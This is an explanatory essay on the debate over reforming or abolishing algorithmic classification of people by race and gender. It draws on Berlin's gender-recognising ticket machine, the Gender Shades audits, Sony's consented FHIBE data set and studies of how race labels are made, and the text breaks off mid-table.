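# Reform or abolition of algorithmic classification by race and gender

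## What is the disagreement about?

Algorithmic classification by race and gender uses computer programs to assign people to categories such as "female" or "Black" from a photograph, a voice, a name or other data, usually without asking them. Automatic gender recognition, the best-known kind, began in academic psychology in the late 1980s. Os Keyes wrote in *The Body Instrumental* (2019) that Amazon and IBM were selling it as part of their face-analysis services, and that people had used it for academic research, targeted advertising and controlling access to single-gender facilities.

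Critics broadly agree that programs that classify people by race or gender make more mistakes about some people than about others, but they disagree about the remedy. Reformers want to keep the systems and change the data, the categories or the rules. Abolitionists want to end something, though they do not all agree on what.

### A ticket machine in Berlin

A small case from Germany illustrates most of the dispute. On 18 March 2019, Equal Pay Day, Berlin's public transport company BVG offered women a ticket at 21% off, the average gap between men's and women's pay. The Local reported that a day ticket cost €5.50 instead of €7. According to the campaign's entry at Cannes Lions (2019), an advertising award, more than 600 ordinary machines sold the ticket. One modified machine, in the Alexanderplatz underground station, used gender recognition to identify women and offer them the discount.

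Only part of the discount worked by camera, though Keyes later wrote as though all of it had. At the ordinary machines, buyers picked the women's ticket themselves. A man could pick it too, but BVG said it would treat any man caught using one as a fare dodger. So BVG used two methods on the same day to establish who counted as a woman for the same discount.

### How a face classifier works

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. To build one for gender, developers collect photographs of faces and label each one, normally "male" or "female". The program turns the pixels of a photograph into a score, *p*, between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the label is "female".

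Training corrects that score. A common method assigns a penalty of −ln *p* when the label is "female" and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is "male". For a photograph labelled "female", a score of 0.99 gets a penalty of about 0.01 and a score of 0.01 gets about 4.6. An automatic procedure then goes through the photographs repeatedly, adjusting the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, to lower the total penalty. Nobody writes rules for features such as jawlines, so anything in the pictures that correlates with the labels (bone structure, but also long hair or make-up) can influence the score.

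Developers test the program on labelled photographs that they kept out of training and count how often its output differs from the label. An overall average can hide large differences between groups, so auditors also calculate the subgroup error rate, the share of one group's photographs that the program gets wrong.

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a tutorial for programmers, explains that somebody has to choose a threshold to turn scores into categories. Everything above the threshold goes into the category. Suppose a woman at Alexanderplatz gets a score of 0.62. With the threshold at 0.5, which Microsoft's *What is classification?* gives as the usual value, she pays €5.50. With the threshold at 0.8, she pays €7. The higher threshold gives fewer men the cheaper fare but denies it to more women. The operator has to decide which of those errors matters more, because a photograph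 can't settle that.

The scores for all categories also have to add up to 1, according to Microsoft's tutorial, so a program with two categories cannot return "neither". A score of 0.5 for each category expresses doubt between male and female, but cannot indicate that the person is non-binary.

A high score also doesn't amount to knowledge of the person. AWS's *detect-faces*, part of the documentation for Amazon's face-analysis service Rekognition, shows a sample result in which the program labels a face "Male" with a confidence of 99.57 out of 100. The documentation lists age range, beard and gender among the attributes a customer can request, but not race. AWS's *Gender* says the prediction is based on physical appearance in one image, and that a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings might be labeled female. Amazon recommends the feature for aggregate statistics, tells customers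 not to use it to determine anyone's gender identity, and advises against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. Whatever software the Berlin machine ran, using it to set an individual's fare looks much closer to the use Amazon warns about than to the one it recommends.

### Four practices that get mixed up

The makers of the Berlin machine wrote, in Ads of the World's *Equal Pay Day FrauenTicket Machine* (2019), that it used "facial recognition". Many people use the phrase that loosely, which causes trouble because an argument or a law aimed at one practice may not apply to another.

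*Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) groups programs by what they determine: whether an image contains a face, what kind of face it is, or whose face it is. The Berlin machine needed only face classification, which determines the kind of face. The paper describes the aim of such software as mimicking subjective human assessments. Face recognition in the strict sense determines whose face it is. It can check a face against one claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it, or search for a match in a stored gallery of many people.

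The stakes can differ a lot. A mistaken classification at Alexanderplatz cost a woman €1.50 on a day ticket. The anthropologist Nina Dewi Toft Djanegara points out in *How do we want to be recognized?* that mistaken matches in police searches have led to the wrongful arrest of Black men. Classification and recognition are distinct by definition, but she also describes engineers who combine them in products that first estimate a person's race or gender and then use the estimate to improve the match.

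An analyst can estimate someone's gender or race without a photograph, using a first name for gender, or a surname and home address for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Researchers also estimate age, gender and race from usernames and profile pictures together. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) covers this approach, including cases where the name suggests one gender and the picture another.

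The remaining practice, self-identification, means recording what people say about themselves. In *Computers are binary, people are not*, an article for the digital rights group Access Now, Daniel Leufer contrasts gender recognition with online forms that offer a longer list of genders or a blank field. He argues that automatic recognition takes away the opportunity to answer. Berlin's ordinary machines came fairly close to self-identification, since the buyer made the claim. But an inspector could still overrule it based on the person's looks, so asking people does not by itself prevent others from classifying them.

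### Classification without a classifier

Until recently, sorting photographs by gender required building or buying a specialized program. Now a user can ask a general AI model that accepts images to describe the person in a picture. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several such models on about 2,000 face photographs, balanced across two genders and seven racial categories. All could attempt the task, but all struggled with the categories "Latino Hispanic" and "Southeast Asian".

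A general model can also treat people differently by race or gender when nobody has asked it to classify them. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) tested five leading models on real photographs in which only the facial features associated with race and gender were edited, while clothes and background stayed the same. The tasks included recommending a salary for the person shown. The models' responses still differed between demographic groups, although the size of the differences varied a good deal with how the task was framed.

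This matters to both reformers and abolitionists because a company can withdraw its gender classifier and still sell a model that will classify people by gender on request. A rule against assigning labels also might not cover a salary recommendation that changes with a person's face but never mentions race.

### The range of positions

Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, favours reform. It says developers should train on data that represent the people a system will be used on and check every step for bias. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy group, has proposed a federal office, modelled on the US drug regulator, that would sort face technologies by risk and set firm limits on their use. The LGBT+ campaign group All Out asked the European Union to ban automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation outright, and complained in March 2024 that the EU's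 AI Act had not fully banned the recognition of gender. Some Black critics, among them the technologist Nabil Hassein in a 2017 essay, object mainly to the police forces that would have the tool.

| Position | What would change | What it would mean for the Berlin machine |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | Training and testing on all groups, with errors reported for each | Retrain the software until it recognises all women about equally well |
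| Better categories, with consent and community control | People choose their categories, agree to take part and help run the system | Ask buyers first, offer more than two answers, give trans and non-binary riders a say in the design |
| Bans on some uses | The law permits low-risk uses and forbids others | Perhaps allow a count of passengers by apparent gender, but forbid setting fares by it |
| No machine assignment of race or gender | Nobody builds or uses such classifiers | Remove the camera and sell the ticket as the other machines did |
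| Abolition of the institutions that use it | Police or border agencies lose their powers or cease to exist | Very little: a transport company's discount is not the target |

One person can hold several of these positions at once. In an interview with VentureBeat a month after the Berlin campaign, Keyes proposed requiring people's consent before their pictures enter a face data set, letting them withdraw, and having a public body vet government purchases. Keyes said these measures would make the technology "less actively bad" but that the technology should ultimately be illegal. *The Body Instrumental*, published that December, is less accommodating, arguing that adding categories, caveats or consent mechanisms implicitly accepts that the technology will be deployed.

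Those two statements are in tension, and much of the argument between reformers and abolitionists is about the same tension. An abolitionist has reason to support consent rules if they reduce harm while a campaign for a ban continues, but the rules may also delay the ban by making the technology respectable. Keyes thought the Berlin discount had this second effect and called it an "exclusionary stunt", arguing that convenient and well-meant uses make a technology familiar. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics that one day's ticket sales cannot confirm.

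### What abolitionists want to abolish

The most limited target is a single machine, a single product, or one institution's use of it. For example, the American city bans that Toft Djanegara describes stop government agencies from using facial recognition but do not restrict private companies. Demands to dismantle a police force are far more ambitious, but they also concern who holds the system, and someone could make them without having a view on whether a shop may count its female customers.

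A broader target is classifying people from outside, whoever does it and for whatever purpose. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic labels of perceived gender and race to look for bias in a huge collection of web pictures used to train AI. They labelled more than 276 million image regions showing people, and found that the collection disproportionately linked men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related content. Someone who opposes all machine assignment of race has to oppose that audit as well, or explain why it is an exception. The narrower demand avoids this problem.

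Whether to abolish the categories themselves is a separate question. Most opponents of gender recognition are not asking for a world in which nobody is officially a man or a woman, or in which race has stopped meaning anything. The German queer organisation LSVD answered "No" to the title question of its brochure on gender self-determination, *Soll Geschlecht jetzt abgeschafft werden?* (2022) ("Should gender now be abolished?"). Toft Djanegara doubts that computers should recognise race or gender at all, yet she values shared identities as a basis for political organising. A person can just as coherently hope that racial categories eventually disappear and still want employers to record them now to catch discrimination.

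### Two questions

Much of the dispute is about whether a system works equally well for everyone, and whether anyone should use algorithms to classify people by race or gender at all. Researchers can test the first question, and the best-known example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*, which found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. Good test results do not answer the second question, because it concerns the purpose of classification and the authority to do it.

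Berlin shows how far apart the two can be. Even if the machine at Alexanderplatz had never made a mistake, it would have given the discount to a well-paid woman and refused it to a badly paid man. In *Frauen bevorzugende Preisgestaltung und zivilrechtliches Benachteiligungsverbot* (2019), a legal briefing on cheaper prices for women, the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) quotes the view that relief based on income could achieve the same end without sorting anyone by gender. BVG might reply that it wanted to draw attention to unequal pay, and that an income test would not have made the news. But BVG also made the point at 600 machines without using a camera.

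Keyes also argues from the history of medicine that accuracy is not enough. In 1966 the endocrinologist Harry Benjamin published a scale that sorted trans patients into six types, and doctors used it to decide who should get treatment. People who did not fit his idea of a "true transsexual" went without care, and some came to doubt that they were trans. Keyes concludes that once institutions depend on a measuring tool, it changes what it measures. The comparison is not exact, since a billboard that picks the wrong advertisement has far less power over a person than a doctor who can withhold surgery. Keyes concedes that the effect on any individual might be smaller, but expects harm to accumulate as thousands of small devices classify the same person every day.

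The two questions overlap when none of the available answers is right, because an error rate assumes that one of them is. Neither of the Alexanderplatz machine's two answers was right for a non-binary passenger, and adding photographs to the training set would not have supplied one that was. Keyes's 2018 study of gender recognition research had already raised this problem.

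## What have inclusive data sets achieved?

Adding photographs can help with a more common failure, in which the right answer is available but the program picks the other. Reformers have a strong argument here. Researchers have shown that a modest set of well-chosen photographs can expose differences in error rates between groups, and that companies can then reduce them within months. A ban might take years or never come, and reformers can argue that until it does, a darker-skinned woman is better off with a program that classifies her correctly.

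The public evidence is much stronger for testing programs on inclusive data sets than for training them on such data, because companies rarely disclose the pictures they train on.

### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, began by checking two standard collections of test photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection, although its makers had aimed for geographic diversity, and 86.2% of the other. A program could therefore do well on either collection while failing on most darker-skinned people.

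So they built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many women sat in their parliaments and because their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. Politicians were also convenient because they are public figures and governments post their portraits under permissive licences.

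Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race because racial categories change from country to country and people who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones. They and a third annotator placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and a dermatologist decided the final label. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The annotators labelled gender by the politician's name, title (such as Mr or Ms) and appearance.

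In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the percentage of each group that each classifier misclassified.

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
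| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

IBM's program misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. The results for Face++ show why it was useful to examine skin type and gender together. Face++ misclassified a third of darker-skinned women, but it made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men and did tolerably on lighter-skinned women, so neither dark skin nor being a woman explains the high error rate by itself.

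### How an average hides the gap

None of the three companies had published accuracy figures for its gender classifier on existing tests. If IBM had published a single figure for these portraits, it would have been 87.9% correct, which sounds respectable. That figure is a weighted average. Each group's error rate counts in proportion to the group's share of the portraits, which was 21.3% for darker-skinned women, 25.0% for darker-skinned men, 23.3% for lighter-skinned women and 30.3% for lighter-skinned men:

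0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1

Darker-skinned women contribute 7.4 of those 12.1 points. They made up about a fifth of the portraits and about three fifths of the mistakes.

The average error also depends on who is in the test. In the older collection, which its makers had meant to be geographically diverse, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's program had kept the same error rate for each group on that collection, its overall error would have been about 5.1%. IBM could have more than halved its reported error with the same program by choosing the older test.

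(The paper labels its error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally describes how often a "female" result is correct. But the figures only average out to the overall error if they are the share of each group's portraits that the program got wrong, and the paper's discussion treats them that way too.)

### What Gender Shades left open

Bad photographs from African parliaments cannot be the main cause of the gap. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were sharp and evenly lit and included both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and no other South Africans. Only 91 of the South Africans had lighter skin, however, so the perfect scores for that group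 come from a small sample.

The check does not prove that skin colour itself caused the programs' errors, because darker skin may go along with facial shapes, or ways of displaying gender, that were rare in the training pictures. A developer trying to fix the problem would want to know which of these was the cause, but an outsider can't find out without access to the training data.

The paper calls the companies' two categories a "reductionist view of gender" that leaves out transgender identities, but uses them because the programs offer no others. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) recounts that later audits with trans people's photographs found even worse results. The companies had not documented whether their programs were supposed to detect gender identity or biological sex, so customers could not have known what a correct answer was. The skin scale is also biased, since three of its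 six types cover people usually seen as white and only three cover everyone else.

Buolamwini and Gebru also described their portraits as an easy test because the politicians were posing with neutral or smiling expressions. Everyday pictures would probably produce more errors. They added that accountability should include consent and a way to seek redress, but did not pursue either.

### What the companies did next

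Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, which were not in the first audit. The table gives each program's error rate.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
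|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 0.0 |

This is the best single piece of evidence for reform. Microsoft's gap between the two groups shrank from about 21 percentage points to under two in little more than a year, and nobody had to accept worse results in exchange. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points at the three companies, as expected when most of the mistakes had been on a single group.

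The reason the programs improved is less clear. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, performed much as the named companies had in 2017. That fits the idea that public embarrassment led the named companies to improve. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well, from a worse start. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all stressed the importance of diverse training data but did not publish what theirs contained, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of new pictures from that of other changes to the programs. A company could also have rebuilt the test from the parliaments' websites and tuned its program to pass. The researchers mention this possibility, though it is less likely because they had not shared their collection.

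IBM's results show that the measured error depends heavily on which answers an auditor counts. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini counted whichever label got the higher score. IBM's figure might be the relevant one for a customer who discards every doubtful answer and asks the person instead, but a ticket machine that always quotes a price has to use the doubtful answers too.

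Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up audit also has a gap, because they left out any portrait in which a program failed to find a face. Buolamwini began this work after face-analysis software failed to detect her until she put on a white mask, as she recalls in *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Buolamwini, 2024), her testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights. The audit would not have counted that kind of failure as an error.

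### Results from 2025 and 2026

Those figures describe products from 2018. More recent tests use different programs and pictures, so their results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. The newer tests suggest that some classifiers now make very few mistakes on straightforward pictures, while others still fail badly on particular kinds of faces.

The best recent scores come from *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which compared three programs on 1,832 AI-generated faces. FairFace, whose makers balanced its training photographs by race, and CLIP, a general OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, both got gender right more than 99% of the time and race 95% to 96% of the time. DeepFace, an open-source program, got gender right 93% of the time and race 88% of the time. FairFace's score fits the case for inclusive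 training data, but CLIP did about as well after training on web pictures that nobody had balanced by race.

These scores probably overstate the programs' accuracy. The "correct" label for each face was whatever the researchers had asked the generator to draw, such as "a group of three Black women". An image generator is likely to draw Black women as they typically look in its training pictures, and a classifier with similar training will recognise them easily, but real people vary more.

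*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) also used generated faces and got very different results by adding words such as "happy", "unhappy" and "unattractive" to the requests. With pictures from one generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, a classifier called InsightFace recognised 84.8% of the "happy" women as women but only 28.5% of the "unhappy" ones. With pictures from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, it recognised only 1.0% of the "unhappy" Black women as women and labelled nearly all of them as men, whereas random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The generator may be partly responsible, since it might draw unhappy women in a way that people would also read as male. But parliamentary portraits could not have revealed a problem like this, because the faces in them are neutral or smiling.

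An audit can only find gaps between the groups it compares. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested two gender classifiers on people with and without Down syndrome. A data set balanced by skin type and gender does not allow this comparison. The classifiers were about 7 and 4 percentage points less accurate for people with Down syndrome, and the differences grew to 24 and 15 points when the researchers considered only answers with at least 99% confidence. A high confidence threshold, which IBM had used, can therefore make a classifier look better overall while leaving one group with far fewer usable answers.

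Systems trained on inclusive data sets also still perform poorly on darker-skinned women. According to *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), even careful data collection has not solved this problem for groups defined by both skin colour and gender, and developers need to change their training methods as well as their data.

Better classifiers also help researchers audit other systems. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Girrbach and colleagues audited image generators by using DeepFace to count the men and women in 8,100 generated pictures of people in various occupations. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of them as men. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace's label on 48. The check was small, but as the researchers argue, only an implausibly large and one-sided error could turn an even split into a majority of that size.

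### Where the photographs come from

A developer who wants to close an accuracy gap by training has to obtain many more pictures of faces from the group that the program gets wrong. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a data set meant to help researchers reduce bias in face recognition and similar software. NBC News then found that it included pictures used without permission from the people shown or the photographers, according to Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*.

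The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where their owners had posted them under Creative Commons licences. Such a licence lets others reuse a photographer's work, but it does not show that the person in the picture agreed to let a company measure their face. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) say in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that many developers wrongly assume the licence resolves privacy concerns.

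With Diversity in Faces, IBM tried to repair one injustice by committing another, and both could easily affect the same people. IBM did not ask people before including their photographs, and even someone whom classifiers often get wrong might prefer those errors to finding their holiday pictures in a data set for face recognition.

### Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark

Sony AI, a research division of Sony, has made the most developed attempt so far to build an inclusive data set properly. In November 2025, Xiang and colleagues published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature*. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Everyone in it signed a consent form, and the median person photographed earned 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

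Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, whereas most earlier data sets had relied on strangers' guesses. Project leader Alice Xiang explained in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the team asked for pronouns because people often state them publicly, while recording their sex or gender identity can reveal more than they want known. The team asked about ancestry instead of race because racial categories differ between countries.

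People can withdraw later and keep their pay. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) describe the procedure in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*. Sony verifies who is asking, removes the pictures and labels, uploads a new version of the data set and emails all users to ask them to delete the old one, normally within 30 days. Where possible, it replaces the missing pictures with similar ones. Sony does not monitor what users do with their copies, and a withdrawal does not affect research or software already produced with the data. Even so, nobody in Diversity in Faces had been offered anything comparable before IBM used their picture.

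Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, kept just over a third of them, and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and a data platform. That comes to roughly $74 for each published image, not counting the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project. Xiang and colleagues consider the cost a serious obstacle to collecting training data this way, since training takes far more images than testing. They are surely right about universities and small firms. But the collection fees alone were about $30 for each image kept, and at that rate a million images would cost $30 million, which a large technology company could afford.

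Fraud may be the harder problem. The team discarded 5,855 images because of faulty consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because it suspected that people had sent in pictures of somebody else. It then searched by hand for a random 400 of the remaining participants and found pictures of 14 online, so it estimated that about 3.5% of participants were suspect. Xiang and colleagues think their well-intentioned pay rates may have contributed. Decent pay, with higher rates for groups that were hard to recruit, gave people a reason to pretend to belong to those groups.

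#### Who is missing

Hutiri and Hoag report that Sony did not accept residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington state, mainland China or countries under US sanctions. Sony probably excluded the American states because several of them have strict laws on biometric data. If so, laws that protect people's biometric data also kept those people out of a test designed for their benefit. Participants also had to be adults and pass a short English test.

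The data set is uneven in almost the opposite way from older collections. About 45% of the images come from Africa, 41% from Asia and Oceania, and only 4% from Europe. Older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented. The images cover 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images per combination. A single mistake in nine images changes the error rate by 11 percentage points, so researchers can't say much about most of these groups individually.

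#### What Sony found in existing models

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing programs on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or checking whether two pictures show the same person. Programs tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They tended to do worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied a lot between programs. One face detector did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, and another did worst on a group of men of European ancestry.

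Some of the explanations suggest that adding more faces is not always the remedy. Three programs for comparing faces were less accurate for people who use "she", and the researchers traced the difference to the greater variety of their hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the program less sensitive to hair, without collecting more pictures of women. In another test, programs that look for people in a scene were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE, but a different data set had shown the reverse. For one of those programs, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only pictures showing most of the body. The earlier paper's South African check served a similar purpose, but FHIBE's detailed labels let researchers rule out many more explanations.

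The team also examined two general models. CLIP, which scored above 99% on gender with generated faces, often misgendered real people whose hairstyles did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he". The two studies set CLIP different tasks, so their results are not strictly comparable, but the contrast supports the suspicion that generated faces are too easy to classify. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, got pronouns wrong five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". When asked neutrally about someone's occupation, it sometimes answered with stereotypes such as "drug dealer" or "prostitute", depending on the person's ancestry and pronouns.

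### Whether the task is worth doing

Whether people benefit from a narrower gap depends on how the classification is used. If the Berlin ticket machine had run IBM's program, the improvement between 2017 and 2018 would have given more darker-skinned women the cheaper fare. In her testimony, Buolamwini cites an Intercept investigation alleging that IBM had worked with New York's police on searching for suspects by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair. A more accurate classifier would make such searches more effective, with little benefit to the people they target.

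Buolamwini now puts much more weight on the dangers of accurate systems than *Gender Shades* did. The 2018 paper concluded that accountability would require inclusive tests and separate error rates for each group. In 2024 she told the commission that even flawless face recognition "would still be dangerous", because it would strengthen surveillance, and that governments could still choose not to use it. She wanted the law to cover face classification as well as recognition, so that companies could not escape the rules by estimating race or gender without identifying anyone. In a 2026 interview on PRINT Magazine's podcast *Design Matters*, she said that more inclusive data sets had turned out not to be enough, since "accurate systems can be abused".

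She still supports measurement. In the same testimony, she points to large gaps in the US government's tests of face recognition, and asks the agency that runs airport security to publish its error rates by race, gender, age and skin colour. Better figures can help to make the case for stopping the airport programme. The Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded, has since called for it to stop, according to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA’s ‘facial recognition experiment’*.

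Sony's terms for FHIBE forbid users to infer anyone's race or gender from the pictures, or to train AI with the data set except to develop methods of detecting or reducing bias. Xiang told AIhub that the team did not want people to train race or gender classifiers on it. Under the terms that Hutiri and Hoag set out, users also may not use FHIBE to evaluate tools for biometric categorisation, a term that would normally cover a commercial gender classifier, so an auditor repeating *Gender Shades* on today's products would apparently need other photographs.

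## What do race and gender labels measure?

New photographs would also need labels, and an auditor would have to decide what makes a label correct. If the labels are poor, a system can have a low error rate and still make many mistakes.

Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity. A construct is something abstract that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or depression. A measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is named after. A depression questionnaire might give someone the same score every week and still mostly measure how tired they are.

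Suppose strangers label photographs of 100 women and mark six of the women "male". Measured against those labels, a classifier that reproduces them exactly has an error rate of 0%, although it gets six women wrong, while one that classifies all 100 women correctly has an error rate of 6%. Training on the labels would push the second classifier towards the first, because it penalises any departure from them. Adding photographs doesn't help if the same kind of stranger labels them.

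A researcher could at least ask the six women their gender, but it is harder to say what would make the strangers' judgments of race correct.

### Four collections of faces

*One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) tested whether the same racial category means the same thing in different data sets. It used four collections of photographs that researchers use to study bias, FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, which all have labels equivalent to Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each collection, expecting it to learn the rules the labellers had followed, and compared the classifiers' answers.

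The classifier trained on BFW matched 90.3% of the labels on BFW photographs left out of its training, but only 64.1% of the labels in FairFace. The FairFace classifier's match rate fell less, from 85.7% on its own collection to an average of 81.0% on the other three. So the collections' definitions of each race have a common core, but a figure for "accuracy on race" means little unless the researcher states which collection's labels were used.

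The drop could also have occurred because BFW shows only 800 people, so its classifier may have been tested on faces unlike those it was trained on. To check, Khan and Fu split each collection into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Except for LAOFIW, classifiers from the same collection agreed more than classifiers from different collections did, despite having much less training data. Khan and Fu conclude that the labellers followed conflicting rules. That is probably part of the explanation, but the differences were modest, and thirds of one collection also share sources and gaps, which would make their classifiers agree too.

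They measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If classifiers gave matching answers 80% of the time, and would have matched 25% of the time by guessing, kappa would be 0.55 / 0.75, or about 0.73. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Across the four collections, kappa averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White.

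Khan and Fu suspected that the high figure for Black faces reflected a stereotype shared by all the collections. They gathered 298 more photographs by hand, from two distant ethnic groups in each category's home region, and ran the four classifiers on them.

| Category | Group with more agreement | Kappa | Group with less agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian | 0.89 | Ethiopian | 0.58 |
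| White | Icelandic | 0.94 | Sardinian | 0.49 |
| East Asian | Korean | 0.96 | Filipino | 0.47 |
| South Asian | Bengali | 0.70 | Balochi | 0.35 |

Most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa. Khan and Fu suggest that if the collections draw heavily on pictures from the United States, classifiers trained on them may agree about Black faces because the training data include few East Africans. Classifiers that all learned the same narrow idea of a category will agree with each other whether or not that idea is right.

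These figures are imprecise because each group has 27 to 49 faces, taken from sources as different as festival pictures and lists of politicians. But the gaps are large. They also show a limit of balanced data sets, since a collection could contain equal numbers of all four categories and still include no Ethiopians or Baloch.

### How the labels get made

Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, studied where such labels come from by reviewing 277 research papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019. They listed the image databases mentioned in the papers and read the documentation of 92. In 33 databases, every picture had a label for gender, race or both. All 33 had gender labels and 15 had race labels.

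Most database makers didn't explain their labels. For race, the makers of six of the 15 databases described how they had assigned the labels, and three of those also gave a source or justification for their categories. For gender, the makers of four of the 33 databases described the process, and the makers of two (the parliamentary portraits from *Gender Shades* and IBM's Diversity in Faces) justified the categories. Without documentation, a user of the database can't tell what the labels measure, though its absence doesn't prove that the labels are bad.

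The racial categories varied widely. One database had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity pictures, was described by its makers as containing "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" people, which they called "all the major races in the world". The gender categories were nearly always male and female, although the PubFig database had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for other women.

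Race labels in MORPH, one of the better-documented databases, can measure different things. The photographs came from public records, and the research team found 33 people whose recorded race changed from one picture to another. For some, the team used the race recorded on at least half of the pictures. For others, they looked at the pictures and chose a race if they broadly agreed. They labelled the rest "Other". A race label in MORPH might therefore reflect what clerks had written, what the researchers thought they saw, or the researchers' failure to agree, and a program trained on the database treats all three alike.

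PubFig, a dataset of face pictures, includes only labels on which three paid online workers all agreed. This removes careless answers, but it also removes people whose appearance strangers disagree about. A classifier tested on the remaining pictures is never tested on the people it is most likely to get wrong.

Gender labels also come from different sources. Buolamwini and Gebru used politicians' names and titles, while the makers of other databases used a film website's entries or family roles such as "daughter" and "husband". For most people these sources give the same answer, so a classifier can match the labels very often. When a person's documents, appearance and own account of their gender differ, the "correct" label depends on which source the labeller used.

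### Several kinds of race

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) argues that better documentation would help but would not uncover one true racial label for each person. The paper objects to treating race as a fixed attribute, like blood type, and describes it instead as a relation of power. On this account, institutions such as censuses, courts and housing markets have sorted people into groups and treated the groups unequally, and someone's race is their position in that arrangement. People created the categories and could have created different ones, but being placed in one has real consequences.

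Hanna and colleagues adapt a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth that separates several things people mean by "race". These include how a person describes themselves in their own words, which box they tick on a form, what race others see them as, what race they believe others see, and physical features such as skin colour and hair texture. How others see a person can change once they hear the person's accent or surname. Roth also included ancestry, but Hanna and colleagues leave it out, citing geneticists and sociologists who criticise the use of "race" to describe genetic ancestry.

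Marcus, a hypothetical man, has three white grandparents and a Black grandmother, who raised him. He ticks "Black" on forms, but strangers usually take him for Hispanic. All three labels in the table are correct, and each suits a different purpose.

| Dimension | How a researcher would record it | Marcus's label | What it suits |
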